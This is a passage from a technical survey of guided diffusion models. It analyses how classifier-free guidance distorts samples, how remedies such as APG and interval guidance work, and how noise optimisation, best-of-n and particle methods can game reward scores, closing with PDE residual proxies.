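As with classifier guidance, multiplying the gradient by ω at every noise level does not in general produce the sharpened distribution that the CFG formula suggests. That distribution is proportional to p(x) p(c | x)^ω and favours samples that clearly belong to the class.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) illustrates the mismatch with two classes that do not overlap. For a finished sample, p(c | x) is either 0 or 1, so raising it to the power ω changes nothing, and the sharpened distribution is the ordinary class distribution at every ω. A noisy state could still come from either class, so p(c | x_t) lies between 0 and 1 and has a gradient. This gradient is the exact guidance term, but CFG multiplies it by ω, which makes it ω times too strong.

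*Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026) derives exact formulas for a case with overlapping classes, where the data and the condition are jointly normal, the score functions are exact, and the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. The table compares CFG samples with the sharpened distribution when knowing the condition halves the variance of the data. For each, it gives the distance of the mean from the centre of all the data, and the variance, both relative to the true class distribution.

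| ω | Distance of mean, sharpened | Distance of mean, CFG | Variance, sharpened | Variance, CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 1.99 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

CFG moves samples farther than sampling from the sharpened distribution would, and narrows their spread more. In another toy example, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) finds that strong guidance also sends some samples into regions where the original data are rare.

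### Overshooting the class

With two classes, the unconditional prediction is an average of the two class predictions, weighted by how probable each class is given x_t. Substituting this into the CFG formula gives the guided prediction of the clean sample:

x̂_guided = x̂_c + (ω − 1) × P(other class | x_t) × (x̂_c − x̂_other)

Here x̂_c and x̂_other are the predicted clean samples for the two classes. The added push points away from the other class and fades only when that class becomes very unlikely.

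In a two-dimensional test by Chidambaram and colleagues, each class fills a square of width 1, one centred at −2 on the horizontal axis and the other at 2. In pure noise both classes are equally probable, so at ω = 4 the guided prediction is 2 + 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 8, while the target square ends at 2.5. Strong guidance can therefore carry a sample past the square. There the other class becomes unlikely, so the guidance push fades and the ordinary conditional prediction pulls the sample back. The sample reaches the far edge too late to move much further in.

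As a result, the samples crowd along the edge farthest from the other class. Chidambaram and colleagues call such extreme examples archetypes. A perfect classifier gives every point in the square the same probability, so the guidance procedure alone causes the crowding.

They prove the crowding for one-dimensional classes, but the proof requires a guidance scale with more than 4,000 digits. They say they made no effort to find the smallest scale for which it holds. The evidence for ordinary scales comes from their simulations, in which ω = 4 already concentrated the samples sharply. For overlapping normal distributions, which have no edge, they prove that most samples keep moving outward as ω grows, at least in proportion to √ω.

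Overshooting also exposes the sampler to model errors. Samples that overshoot the class enter regions that noisy training data rarely reach, so a network can be wrong there with almost no effect on its training loss. Chidambaram and colleagues construct an extreme case. They keep the conditional and unconditional score functions exact up to a certain distance and replace both with the score function of pure noise beyond it. The two predictions agree in that outer region, so nothing pulls the sample back and it stays where it entered.

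The average error in this construction can be arbitrarily small if ω is large enough. With the constants in the proof, however, the sample ends up outside the data only when ω exceeds about 6 × 10²⁷. The result shows how a small average error can ruin a guided sample, but it does not predict the guidance scale at which a real image generator fails.

In trained models, the swing and return also appeared on handwritten digits at high scales. The images looked best at ω = 4, the largest scale tested without a clear return. On ImageNet, with classifier guidance, the swing and return did not appear even at a scale of 25, but pixel values increasingly fell outside the valid range of 0 to 255. Images looked best at a scale of 5, the largest without such values. Both rules for choosing a scale are easy to apply, but the evidence for them is a handful of scales judged by eye.

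Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, locate the cause elsewhere. Unconditional image models produce much poorer pictures than conditional ones, so they treat the unconditional model as a crude approximation. In their analysis, the conditional data form several clusters, while the unconditional model is a single normal distribution around the same centre. Guidance then has two effects:

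- It stretches each cluster's distance from the centre, and its variance, by a factor of ω.
- It concentrates the samples around the one that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero.

For clusters at −3 and 3 with a variance of 1, their formula gives a median of about 8.1 for samples on the positive side when ω = 3. Samples concentrate around the zero-noise sample only up to a limit, so they never collapse to a single point. Pfrommer and colleagues report both effects in large pretrained image models, though the collapse is limited.

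### Many classes in high dimensions

Examples in one or two dimensions may exaggerate the problem. Earlier theoretical work found that, for two well-separated clusters in high-dimensional space, CFG samples the correct class distribution. Guidance has little effect because the other class becomes unlikely early in generation, and the remaining steps erase that effect.

Ventura and colleagues show that this depends on the number of classes. They study M classes, each a round cluster in d dimensions, again with exact score functions. As the noise falls, the probability of any particular wrong class becomes exponentially small in d. But the strength of guidance depends on the combined probability of all the wrong classes. If M grows more slowly than exponentially with d, this total still vanishes near the start of sampling, and the distortion disappears. If M grows like exp(βd) for a fixed β,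 there are enough wrong classes to offset their small individual probabilities. Guidance then stays active until much later, or until the end if β is large, and the distortion remains.

They suggest that text-to-image models may approach the exponential case, because prompts can describe so many different scenes. This is plausible, but nobody knows the right values of M and d for a real generator. The number of classes is also not the whole explanation, since CFG clearly reduces variety on ImageNet, which has only 1,000 classes. Many of those classes resemble each other, and the formulas for jointly normal data give a distortion in any number of dimensions when classes overlap.

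Ventura and colleagues measured the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by generating 20 images for each of 50 prompts at several guidance scales. They compared the images using features from two networks, CLIP and DINOv2. As ω rose, the average features for a prompt moved farther from their values at ω = 1, and the features varied along fewer directions. These results match the predicted shift in the mean and loss of variance, but they do not test the predicted role of the number of classes.

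### What guidance improves on average

If CFG misses the sharpened distribution, it is natural to ask what it does achieve. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, prove that for very general data, any ω above 1 lowers the average of

1 / p(c | x)

over the samples. The reason is that reweighting the class distribution by this quantity gives back the unconditional distribution. By moving away from the unconditional prediction, CFG moves away from samples for which the quantity is large.

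A few badly misclassified samples can dominate an average of reciprocal class probabilities. Suppose 99 samples have a class probability of 0.9 and one has a probability of 0.01. The average reciprocal is 2.10. If guidance raises the lowest probability to 0.1 and lowers the other 99 to 0.85, the average falls to 1.26, although 99 samples have become harder to recognise.

Jiao and colleagues checked the distinction on 20,000 ImageNet samples per guidance scale, using an Inception classifier. The average improved as the scale rose, but at every scale some samples had a lower class probability than without guidance. They note that lowering the average reciprocal is somewhat similar to raising Inception Score, which helps explain why Inception Score keeps rising in Ho and Salimans's results while FID gets worse. The theorem covers only how recognisable the class is, so an image can score well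 on this measure even if its colours are unnatural or its composition is the same as every other sample's.

### Oversaturation and adaptive projected guidance

Excessive CFG produces garish colours, harsh contrast, malformed details and simplified compositions that repeat from one image to the next. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) finds that saturation rises steadily with the guidance scale on all three image generators tested, approaching or exceeding that of real images. It also notes that distorted colours and broken structures can inflate the Vendi score, a measure of variety, because they spread the images' features apart without adding new content.

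Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2025), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, trace the saturation to one part of the CFG update. Let Δ be the conditional prediction of the clean sample minus the unconditional one. The guided prediction is then

x̂_guided = x̂_c + (ω − 1) Δ

They split Δ into a part parallel to x̂_c, which is a multiple of that image, and an orthogonal remainder. Adding a positive multiple of an image to itself increases its contrast. If the parallel part is 5% as long as x̂_c and points the same way, it multiplies every pixel value by 1.15 at ω = 4 and by 1.7 at ω = 15. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a value of 0.7 becomes 1.19 at ω = 15, which is brighter than a screen can show. The differences between the colour channels grow by the same factor, so colours become more intense.

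Sadat and colleagues show images made with each part alone. The parallel part mostly added saturation, while the orthogonal part improved quality without it. Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), therefore keeps the orthogonal part and multiplies the parallel part by a number η close to zero. It makes two further changes:

- Rescaling shortens Δ whenever its length exceeds a chosen limit, so that no single step moves the prediction too far.
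- Reverse momentum subtracts a fraction of the accumulated earlier updates, so that guidance does not keep pushing in the same direction.

The split has to use the predicted clean sample, because applying it to the predicted noise gave nearly the same images as ordinary CFG. The extra computation takes about 0.45 milliseconds per step for SDXL, which is negligible next to the 130 milliseconds for running the network.

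Sadat and colleagues compared the methods at the same guidance scales, measuring saturation as the average of the saturation channel over all pixels:

| Model and scale | FID, CFG → APG | Recall, CFG → APG | Saturation, CFG → APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, ω = 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| EDM2-XXL, ω = 2 | 8.65 → 4.94 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.37 → 0.31 |
| DiT-XL/2, ω = 4 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
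| Stable Diffusion 2.1, ω = 10 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| SDXL, ω = 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

The first three models generate ImageNet classes and the last two follow text prompts. Precision stayed within 0.03 of its CFG value throughout, so by this measure the greater variety reduced fidelity only slightly. For SDXL, however, FID and recall barely changed even though saturation fell by more than a third. Lower saturation is not always better, since a grey image has none. Sadat and colleagues therefore compared 100 images from each method with 100 real ImageNet photographs, and the colours from APG were closer to the real ones. APG nevertheless gets low learned preference scores, which tend to favour high guidance scales.

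Removing one component at a time from APG, on ImageNet at ω = 4, shows how much each contributes:

| Version | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APG | 6.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Without the parallel–orthogonal split | 6.63 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Without rescaling | 7.93 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Without reverse momentum | 6.85 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Removing the split increases saturation more than removing either of the other two components, and Sadat and colleagues conclude that the split is mainly responsible for reducing saturation. But without the split, saturation is still only 0.37, compared with 0.46 for ordinary CFG, so the other two components together account for a large part of the reduction. Rescaling contributes most to FID and recall. Limiting the size of the update may therefore be as important as choosing its direction.

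A newer method, *CACFG* (2026), adjusts the guidance according to curvature and also keeps saturation roughly constant as the scale rises. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it matched or improved on the FID of ordinary guidance, and the gains were much larger at high scales. At low scales, restricting the update can be a disadvantage because it limits how far the sampler can search.

### Guidance in the middle of generation

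Another remedy keeps the guidance update unchanged but applies it only at some noise levels. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that guidance is harmful at high noise levels, largely unnecessary at low ones and useful only in between. Restricting it to the middle range improved the best FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels from 1.81 to 1.40. This also saves time because the sampler can skip the unconditional prediction outside that range.

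The theory suggests why. In pure noise, the conditional prediction is the average of the class and the unconditional prediction is the average of all the data, whatever the starting noise. Guidance therefore pushes every sample for a given class in the same direction before the samples have become different pictures. Near the end of sampling, most samples clearly belong to their class, so an accurate model's two predictions nearly agree and guidance has little effect. In the middle, guidance can still redirect samples that are moving toward the wrong class.

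Shortening the interval also reduces the total amount of guidance, which could explain some of the benefit. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* controls for this by giving its schedules the same total. Its own schedule still generally preserved more variety than constant guidance at low to moderate scales, and degraded much less on SDXL at high scales, so timing matters even when the total is fixed. But saturation still rose with the scale when guidance was limited to an interval. Sadat and colleagues report the same weakness and show that interval guidance can be combined with APG.

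Ventura and colleagues propose a different schedule, which starts with strong guidance and lets ω fall below 1 near the end. In their equations, the early steps move the mean away from other classes and the late steps restore the variance. They have not tested the schedule on a trained image model, and its strong early guidance conflicts with what Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found on ImageNet.

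## Optimising the starting noise or choosing among samples

A guidance score works best on finished samples, so a sampler can finish each sample before scoring it to avoid the problems of scoring a guess at the result. It can then trace the score's gradient back to the starting noise and adjust that noise, or generate many samples and keep the one that scores highest. Both methods can still raise the score while making the outputs worse.

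### Direct noise optimisation

Once its random numbers are fixed, a sampler is an ordinary function M that turns noise z into a finished sample M(z). Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, study a method that treats z as something to improve. Direct noise optimisation (DNO) draws z at random and then repeats four steps:

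1. It runs the whole sampler to get M(z).
2. It computes the reward r(M(z)).
3. It carries the gradient back through every sampling step to z.
4. It moves z a short distance along that gradient.

In a deterministic sampler, z is the starting noise. In a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, z also includes that noise. Tang and colleagues use the second kind with 50 steps, which gives the optimiser about 50 times as many numbers to adjust and raises the reward faster. They prove that each gradient step increases the average reward if the steps are small enough and the gradient is not zero, but the proof does not cover how plausible the samples remain.

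In the earlier Gaussian example, DNO loses more variance than tilting does for the same shift in the mean, even with a perfect sampler. The data have mean μ and variance v, and the reward is −|x − a|². An exact deterministic sampler is then M(z) = μ + √v z, and a gradient step of size ℓ on z multiplies each sample's distance from the target a by 1 − 2ℓv. When several steps have shrunk every distance to a fraction q of its original value, the mean has moved a fraction 1 − q of the way to a, and the variance is q²v. A tilted distribution that moves the mean equally far has variance qv. If DNO stops when the mean has moved 67% of the way, it leaves 11% of the variance instead of 33%. If it runs to convergence, every sample equals a.

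Unlike guidance from one guess, DNO does not overshoot the target in this example. But its basic objective contains only the reward, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. With more steps, the reward rises until the samples are all alike.

### The black duck that turned white

Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "black duck" and used brightness as the reward. After 50 gradient steps, the duck was white. A picture of a white duck is realistic, but the base model would rarely produce one for this prompt.

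In a second example, they trained a small model on points in a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre. The reward was highest at a point about 2.0 from the centre. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. An exact model would turn almost any starting noise into a point on the ring, so the samples must have left because of errors in the trained network.

Tang and colleagues trace these errors to improbable noise. The network was trained on Gaussian noise, so its predictions may be poor for noise that a Gaussian would almost never produce. An example is a vector of zeros, which has the highest probability density but practically never occurs in a random draw.

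As with trust sampling, checking only the length of the noise would miss many such cases. Adding 0.1 to each of the 16,384 random numbers that Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from changes the noise's length by less than its usual random variation, but moves the average of the numbers nearly 13 standard deviations from zero.

DNO's optional penalty would detect this shift. It splits the noise into m short groups of k numbers, usually pairs, and measures how far the average group is from zero and how far the groups' covariance matrix is from the identity matrix. Standard inequalities turn each deviation into an upper bound on the probability that real noise would deviate so much. For an average group of length M₁, the bound is

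2 exp( −m M₁² / (2k) )

DNO then maximises the reward plus a multiple of the logarithms of both bounds, averaged over random reorderings of the numbers.

Tang and colleagues tested the penalty with 1,000 random seeds, rewarding brightness for prompts such as "black rabbit" and darkness for prompts such as "white chicken". The penalty slowed the rise in reward slightly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, as measured by CLIPScore and a second image–text score. In the examples they show, the penalised images reached nearly the same reward by changing the background and keeping the animal's colour.

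The penalty made less difference with learned preference scores, because the noise became improbable more slowly. It still helped when the reward was the LAION aesthetic score, by keeping HPSv2 and PickScore from falling during optimisation.

However, the formula misses some kinds of improbable noise. Because it averages over random reorderings, it depends only on which values the noise contains, not on where they are. Sorting ordinary noise so that the largest values are at the top of the picture and the smallest at the bottom doesn't change the penalty, although a random draw would never look like this. An optimiser can therefore arrange the noise into a pattern without increasing the penalty.

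### Penalising changes in the images

*MIRA* makes a broader objection to penalties on noise: closeness in the noise does not imply closeness in the images. The proof uses a simplified chain in which each step multiplies the state by θ and adds normal noise of variance σ². For two starting points z and z′ and many steps, the KL distance between the resulting distributions approaches

(θ² − 1)(z − z′)² / (2σ²)

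when θ is above 1. With σ = 1 and starting points 0.1 apart, this is 0.001 for θ = 1.1 and 0.5 for θ = 10. Since θ can be any size, no single rule converts a distance between noises into a distance between image distributions. The chain is not a real image model, though, and the proof does not establish how large the effect is in one.

The objection also only partly applies to DNO. DNO's penalty tests whether the noise looks random, not whether it is close to its starting value. Two independent random draws are far apart and produce different pictures, but both pictures are usually plausible. The penalty's more serious weakness is that it tests only a few properties of randomness.

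MIRA's alternative is to subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL distance between the images that the optimised noise would produce and those that the original noise would produce. Nobody can compute this distance for a real image model, so the method substitutes a sum over sampling steps:

Σ σ_t² ( ‖score function in the original run‖² − ‖score function in the optimised run‖² )

The score function is proportional to the noise that the model predicts, so this penalty mainly discourages changes that reduce the norm of the predicted noise. The penalty stands in for a KL distance, which is never negative, but it becomes negative whenever the optimised run has score functions with a larger norm. The derivation therefore gives only weak support for the claim that the penalty tracks changes in the images, and the case for using it depends on experiments.

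One experiment compared generated animals with 900 images from the base model, using CMMD, a distance between sets of images based on CLIP features. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA, so MIRA's images did stay closer to the base model. The table shows the aesthetic scores for 45 animal prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also shows how often the vision-language model GPT-4o preferred each method's image to an unguided one:

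| Method | Aesthetic score | Preferred to unguided image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.37 | – | 0.04 min |
| Best of 50 samples | 6.11 | 55.6% | 1.6 min |
| DNO with its penalty | 9.04 | 42.2% | 5 min |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60.0% | 5 min |

DNO raised the aesthetic score far more than the other methods, but GPT-4o preferred the unguided images more often than not. With only 45 prompts, none of the preference rates differs clearly from 50%. GPT-4o was also told to favour natural lighting and avoid oversaturated pictures, criteria that penalise DNO's typical faults.

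The direct comparison with DNO is more convincing. One hundred volunteers saw pairs of images for the same prompt and chose the one they would rather receive, weighing its beauty against how well it matched the prompt. They chose MIRA 80.3% of the time, with ties counted as half. GPT-4o chose MIRA 80.0% of the time on the same task, so the wording of its instructions probably does not explain its choices.

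The study ran each method at one fixed setting for 50 optimisation steps. DNO raised the aesthetic score by 3.7 points and MIRA by only 0.3, less than best-of-50 gained in a third of the time. The result shows that people prefer lightly changed images to heavily optimised ones. Showing that MIRA's penalty gives a better trade-off would require comparing the two methods at equal aesthetic scores, with DNO stopped early. In a separate study with the larger model SDXL and HPSv2 as the reward, MIRA was preferred to DNO only 55.75% of the time.

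### Searching a different space

*Spectral Evolution Search* reports that DNO's penalty also fails to prevent high-frequency artefacts like those in the PickScore images described earlier. Its evidence is four example runs in which PickScore rose by 3 to 4 points. It does not measure the artefacts or how common they are.

The same work finds that fine-grained changes to the starting noise have little effect on the finished image. The artefacts may instead come from the noise that the sampler adds in its last steps, which DNO also changes. That noise can add fine texture when few steps are left to remove it.

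The proposed remedy freezes the fine detail in the starting noise and searches only over its coarse structure. For SDXL, this reduces the search from 65,536 numbers to 256. The search, which needs no gradient, generates ten images, keeps the coarse noise of the five best found so far, fits a normal distribution to those five and draws ten more from it for the next round. After 200 images, the aesthetic score averaged 6.55, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of 200 independent images and 5.22 for a single image. When one score was the reward, the other four were also generally higher than with competing methods. However, four of the five scores build on CLIP, and the tests included no human ratings.

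Freezing the fine detail can block high-frequency artefacts in the starting noise, but it doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. A search over the coarse noise could still turn a black duck white, because overall brightness is the coarsest pattern in an image. The search also shifts the mean of the coarse noise away from zero and shrinks its variance, so the result may not resemble an ordinary random draw.

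Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, optimise a text embedding (the list of numbers that represents a prompt inside the model) instead of the noise. Classifier-free guidance needs an unconditional prediction, which the model makes from the embedding of an empty prompt. The method adjusts this embedding at every sampling step to raise the reward, and penalises large changes to the embedding or the predicted noise. It also tries three possible next states at each step and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

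This gives up DNO's main advantage, because the method scores the predicted clean sample rather than the finished one. Kim and colleagues partly compensate by optimising more in later steps, when the prediction is more accurate. With PickScore as the reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, their method scored 0.315, compared with 0.289 for DNO and 0.218 without guidance. ImageReward, which neither method optimised, rose from 0.34 to 0.95 with their method but only to 0.40 with DNO.

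An optimiser can move a text embedding to values that no text would produce. This weakens Kim and colleagues' argument that the meaningful structure of embeddings prevents the optimiser from exploiting meaningless noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the embedding contains 59,136 numbers, more than the starting noise, so optimising it does not reduce the search space.

Their own test, which rewarded smaller files, shows that gaming remains possible. The method cut the average JPEG from 81 to 34 kilobytes, but ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −0.89 and the aesthetic score from 5.24 to 4.65. DNO made the files slightly smaller and lowered both scores further. Meaningful structure in the embedding did not prevent these losses, though some loss is unavoidable because a detailed picture needs a larger file.

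### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent samples and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no gradient, so it cannot follow an adversarial one. It also has a precise limit on how far it can move from the base model.

Let F(x) be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than x. If ties never occur, the density of the winning sample is

n F(x)^(n−1) p_1(x)

because any of the n samples can win and the other n − 1 must score lower. The KL distance from the base model is the average of log n + (n − 1) log F over winning samples. For the winner, F has density nFⁿ⁻¹ between 0 and 1, so the average of log F is −1/n. This gives

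KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL distance when the logarithm is natural). For n = 200, it gives only 4.3. When scores can tie, the formula is an upper bound. In the example where one street in ten is blue, best-of-16 returns a blue street 81% of the time, at a KL distance of 1.4. The tilted distribution with λ = 3.7 gives the same result.

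Since F is at most 1, the density implies that best-of-n can make any kind of sample at most n times as common as it is under the base model. If the base model produces a flat blue rectangle once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will return one at most 16 times in a million. DNO has no such limit. In the Gaussian example, its KL distance from the base model grows without bound as the samples converge on the target.

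### Choosing between two clusters

Best-of-n can also succeed where a gradient doesn't help. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider data in two equally common clusters, centred at μ and −μ. The reward is 0 for positive samples and −R for negative ones. Under the tilted distribution, the share of positive samples is 1/(1 + exp(−λR)), which approaches 1 as R grows.

Guidance that averages over any finite number of guesses gets a positive sample only half the time. The reward is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient at each guess is zero and the guidance has no effect. Exact guidance avoids this because it averages the reward before taking the gradient. The probability of a positive final sample rises smoothly as x_t increases, so the averaged reward has a nonzero gradient.

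A user who runs the sampler n times and keeps the best result fails only if all n samples are negative, so the probability of success is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In 1,000 simulated trials, Dandapanthula and Boffi found success rates of 74% for n = 2, 93% for n = 4 and 99.6% for n = 8, close to the predicted 75%, 94% and 99.6%.

This reward is an extreme case because it gives gradient methods, including DNO, no gradient to follow. With a smooth reward, finite-guess guidance did favour the better cluster in the simulations. Best-of-n also does not automatically reproduce the tilted distribution. If λR = 1, the correct share of positive samples is 73%, but best-of-4 gives 94%.

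They also tried best-of-n on FLUX.1, with the neon sign that should read "ECLIPSE". The table gives the average probability of a clear sign, as estimated by the vision-language model that also supplied the reward:

| Method | One image | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Guidance from one guess | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Guidance from eight guesses | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
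| Guidance with reward damping | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

With 16 images to choose from, the four methods were practically equal. Selection made up for the damage from one-guess guidance, and adding guidance hardly improved the results. Choosing between two unguided images worked at least as well as generating one image with damped guidance, and took about as long.

These results come from 20 images per method, so the best-of-16 values depend on a few of them. The same model both selected and graded the images, so the scores would have risen even if selection had favoured signs that it wrongly scored highly. Grading with an independent text reader would be a better test.

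### Particle methods

Best-of-n spends most of its effort on samples that it throws away. Particle methods try to save some of that effort by selecting during generation. They run several samples, called particles, in parallel and give each one a weight. If the base model makes the steps, each step multiplies the weight by

exp( λ r(x̂_1 after the step) − λ r(x̂_1 before the step) )

With λ = 3, a particle whose predicted reward rises by 0.5 becomes about 4.5 times as heavy as one whose prediction stays the same. When the weights become too uneven, the method resamples by copying heavy particles, dropping light ones and making the weights equal again.

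These methods also score predictions, but the errors largely cancel. The initial weight is exp(λ r(x̂_1)), where x̂_1 is the prediction from pure noise. Multiplying it by all the later factors cancels every intermediate prediction and leaves exp(λ r(x_1)), the factor in the tilted distribution. Poor predictions therefore do not change the target when there are enough particles, but with only a few, a bad early prediction can permanently eliminate a particle that would have produced a good sample.

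*Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) applies this approach to image generators. When optimising PickScore, its particle method raised the score from 0.218 to 0.258, less than DNO's 0.289. But it did better than DNO on two scores that neither method had optimised. ImageReward reached 0.87, compared with 0.40 for DNO, and the aesthetic score rose from 5.23 to 5.38, while DNO lowered it to 5.08. HPSv2 was about the same for both.

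Human judgements did not confirm this advantage. Sixteen people made 800 comparisons of the particle method, DNO and the text-embedding method. They ranked the particle method first 27% of the time, DNO 31% and the text-embedding method 42%. Higher scores on rewards that a method did not optimise failed to predict which of the two older methods people would prefer, although such scores are useful evidence against gaming.

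Other comparisons are mixed too. *MIRA* was compared with the particle method at equal running time on the same 45 prompts. GPT-4o preferred the particle method's images 62% of the time for the aesthetic reward, but MIRA's 78% of the time for darkness and 80% for brightness. In the SDXL experiments of *Spectral Evolution Search*, a particle method with eight particles and 25 rounds of scoring did slightly worse than best-of-200 on four of five rewards and about the same on the fifth, with the same number of reward evaluations.

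Repeated copying also makes particles more alike, because many of them descend from the same few ancestors. Users who want a varied set of images therefore lose some of the benefit of running many particles, though this may not matter to those who want only one good image.

### When selection games a score

Limiting the distance from the base model does not make selection safe, because some of the base model's own samples may have misleadingly high scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this in the regressional case of Goodhart's law:

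metric = goal + error

Two versions of this model show how much rare large errors matter. In both, the goal follows a standard normal distribution and the errors are independent of it. In one version, the errors are also standard normal. In the other, 99% of images have no error, but the metric overrates the remaining 1% by 10 points. This is a simple stand-in for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

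| n | Normal errors: metric | Normal errors: goal | Rare large errors: metric | Rare large errors: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.0 | 1.51 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.59 | 5.4 | 1.42 |
| 200 | 3.9 | 1.94 | 9.5 | 0.83 |

With normally distributed errors, the goal keeps rising at half the rate of the metric. With rare large errors, selection works better at first because most images have accurate scores. But a set of 200 images has an 87% chance of containing at least one overrated image, which is almost always selected even though its true quality is close to an ordinary sample's. Between n = 16 and n = 200, the metric more than triples while the goal falls by almost half.

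Small sets are safer because choosing the best of n samples can make overrated images at most n times as common. A rate of 1% becomes at most 16% with n = 16, but with n = 200 the limit exceeds 100% and so gives no protection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for errors that follow a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. In one of their examples, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors' standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's, so the metric and the goal have a correlation of about 0.99999. Yet as selection becomes stricter, the average goal rises and then falls sharply toward its value without selection. Among roughly the top 1% of samples, the correlation is negative. With normal errors, the correlation among the top samples shrinks very slowly toward zero as selection becomes stricter, but it stays positive.

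A high correlation on ordinary samples is weak evidence that a score is safe to select on, because selection depends on the score's accuracy among the very highest-scoring samples, which are rare in most test sets. Gradient methods such as DNO increase the risk because they can steer toward large errors rather than only finding them by chance.

Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, which may not hold for images. A learned score may be least reliable on the worst pictures, because its training data included few of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the errors have heavier tails for worse samples. In their example, stricter selection eventually makes the average value of the goal fall without limit, even though the average error is zero at every level of quality.

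## Physical fields, molecules and proteins that pass their guiding test

People can see that a black duck has turned white in an image, but they can't tell by eye whether a pressure field is correct or a protein will fold. Scientific work therefore uses a proxy as the guidance score, such as an equation's residual, a predicted binding strength or a structure predictor's confidence, and researchers often judge the results with the same proxy. Much of the evidence about these proxies comes from training penalties and search methods, so it shows that an optimiser can game the proxy but not how often a guided sampler does.

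### What a residual measures

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates a field, such as pressure or temperature, to its own rates of change. A generator stores the field as values on a grid, so differences between neighbouring values stand in for the rates of change. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained Generation*, consider samples made of a solution u and coefficients a, such as the permeability of a rock. They define the residual as

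R(u, a) = ( F[u], B[a] )

where F is the equation with all its terms on one side and B holds the boundary conditions. The usual loss is |R|², which is zero if the sample satisfies everything at every grid point.

*Diffusion models with physics-guided inference for solving partial differential equations* (2026) treats a residual of zero as a sign that the model has reached the exact solution. This is right if the problem has only one solution and the residual includes every boundary and initial condition. Otherwise, many fields can have a residual of zero. For example, a field that is zero everywhere satisfies the Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid with shocks.

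A small but nonzero residual is harder to interpret. Take the equation −u″ = f between x = 0 and x = 1, with u = 0 at both ends. An error of h sin(kπx) in u produces a residual of hk²π² sin(kπx). A fine ripple with k = 10 and a height of 0.01 gives a residual of height 9.9, while a smooth error with k = 1 and a height of 0.5 gives 4.9. Replacing the ripple with the smooth error halves the residual but makes the error 50 times larger. *Physics-Informed Residuals for Adaptive Mesh Refinement in Finite-Difference PDE Solvers* (2026) explains that connecting a residual to the solution's error requires assumptions about stability, sampling and smoothness.

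The grid adds another problem, which *NeuroForge* (2026) analyses for a neural network that predicts airflow. Even the true field has some residual r* on a grid. If the prediction has an error e, its residual is approximately r* + Le, where L is a linear map. Following the gradient of half the squared residual then changes the error at the rate

d/dt ½|e|² = −|Le|² − (Le)·r*

The last term can be positive and larger than the first. For example, if the prediction is a single number, with L = 1 and r* = 0.1, a perfect prediction has a residual of 0.1, and a correction that removes it creates an error of −0.1. In the airflow tests, low residuals generally went with low errors, so the residual was a useful warning sign, but pushing it down raised the error.

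Calculating the residual with a different formula does not fully solve this. *Ultra Fast PDE Solving via Physics Guided Few-step Diffusion* (2026) trained a fast generator with a residual penalty and tested it with a residual formula that training had not used. The one-step version had a lower residual than an ordinary diffusion model, but its fields were farther from a numerical solution of the same problem. The four-step version did better on both measures.

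### Guidance on the residual

Zhang, Wang and Zou tested residual guidance on a two-dimensional mixture for which they knew the exact score function. The second coordinate was either −1 or +1, and the first was normally distributed around the second's value. They used DPS to request one value of the second coordinate. The guided velocity was least accurate in the middle of generation. The generated samples had the right distribution in the first coordinate but did not satisfy the constraint on the second.

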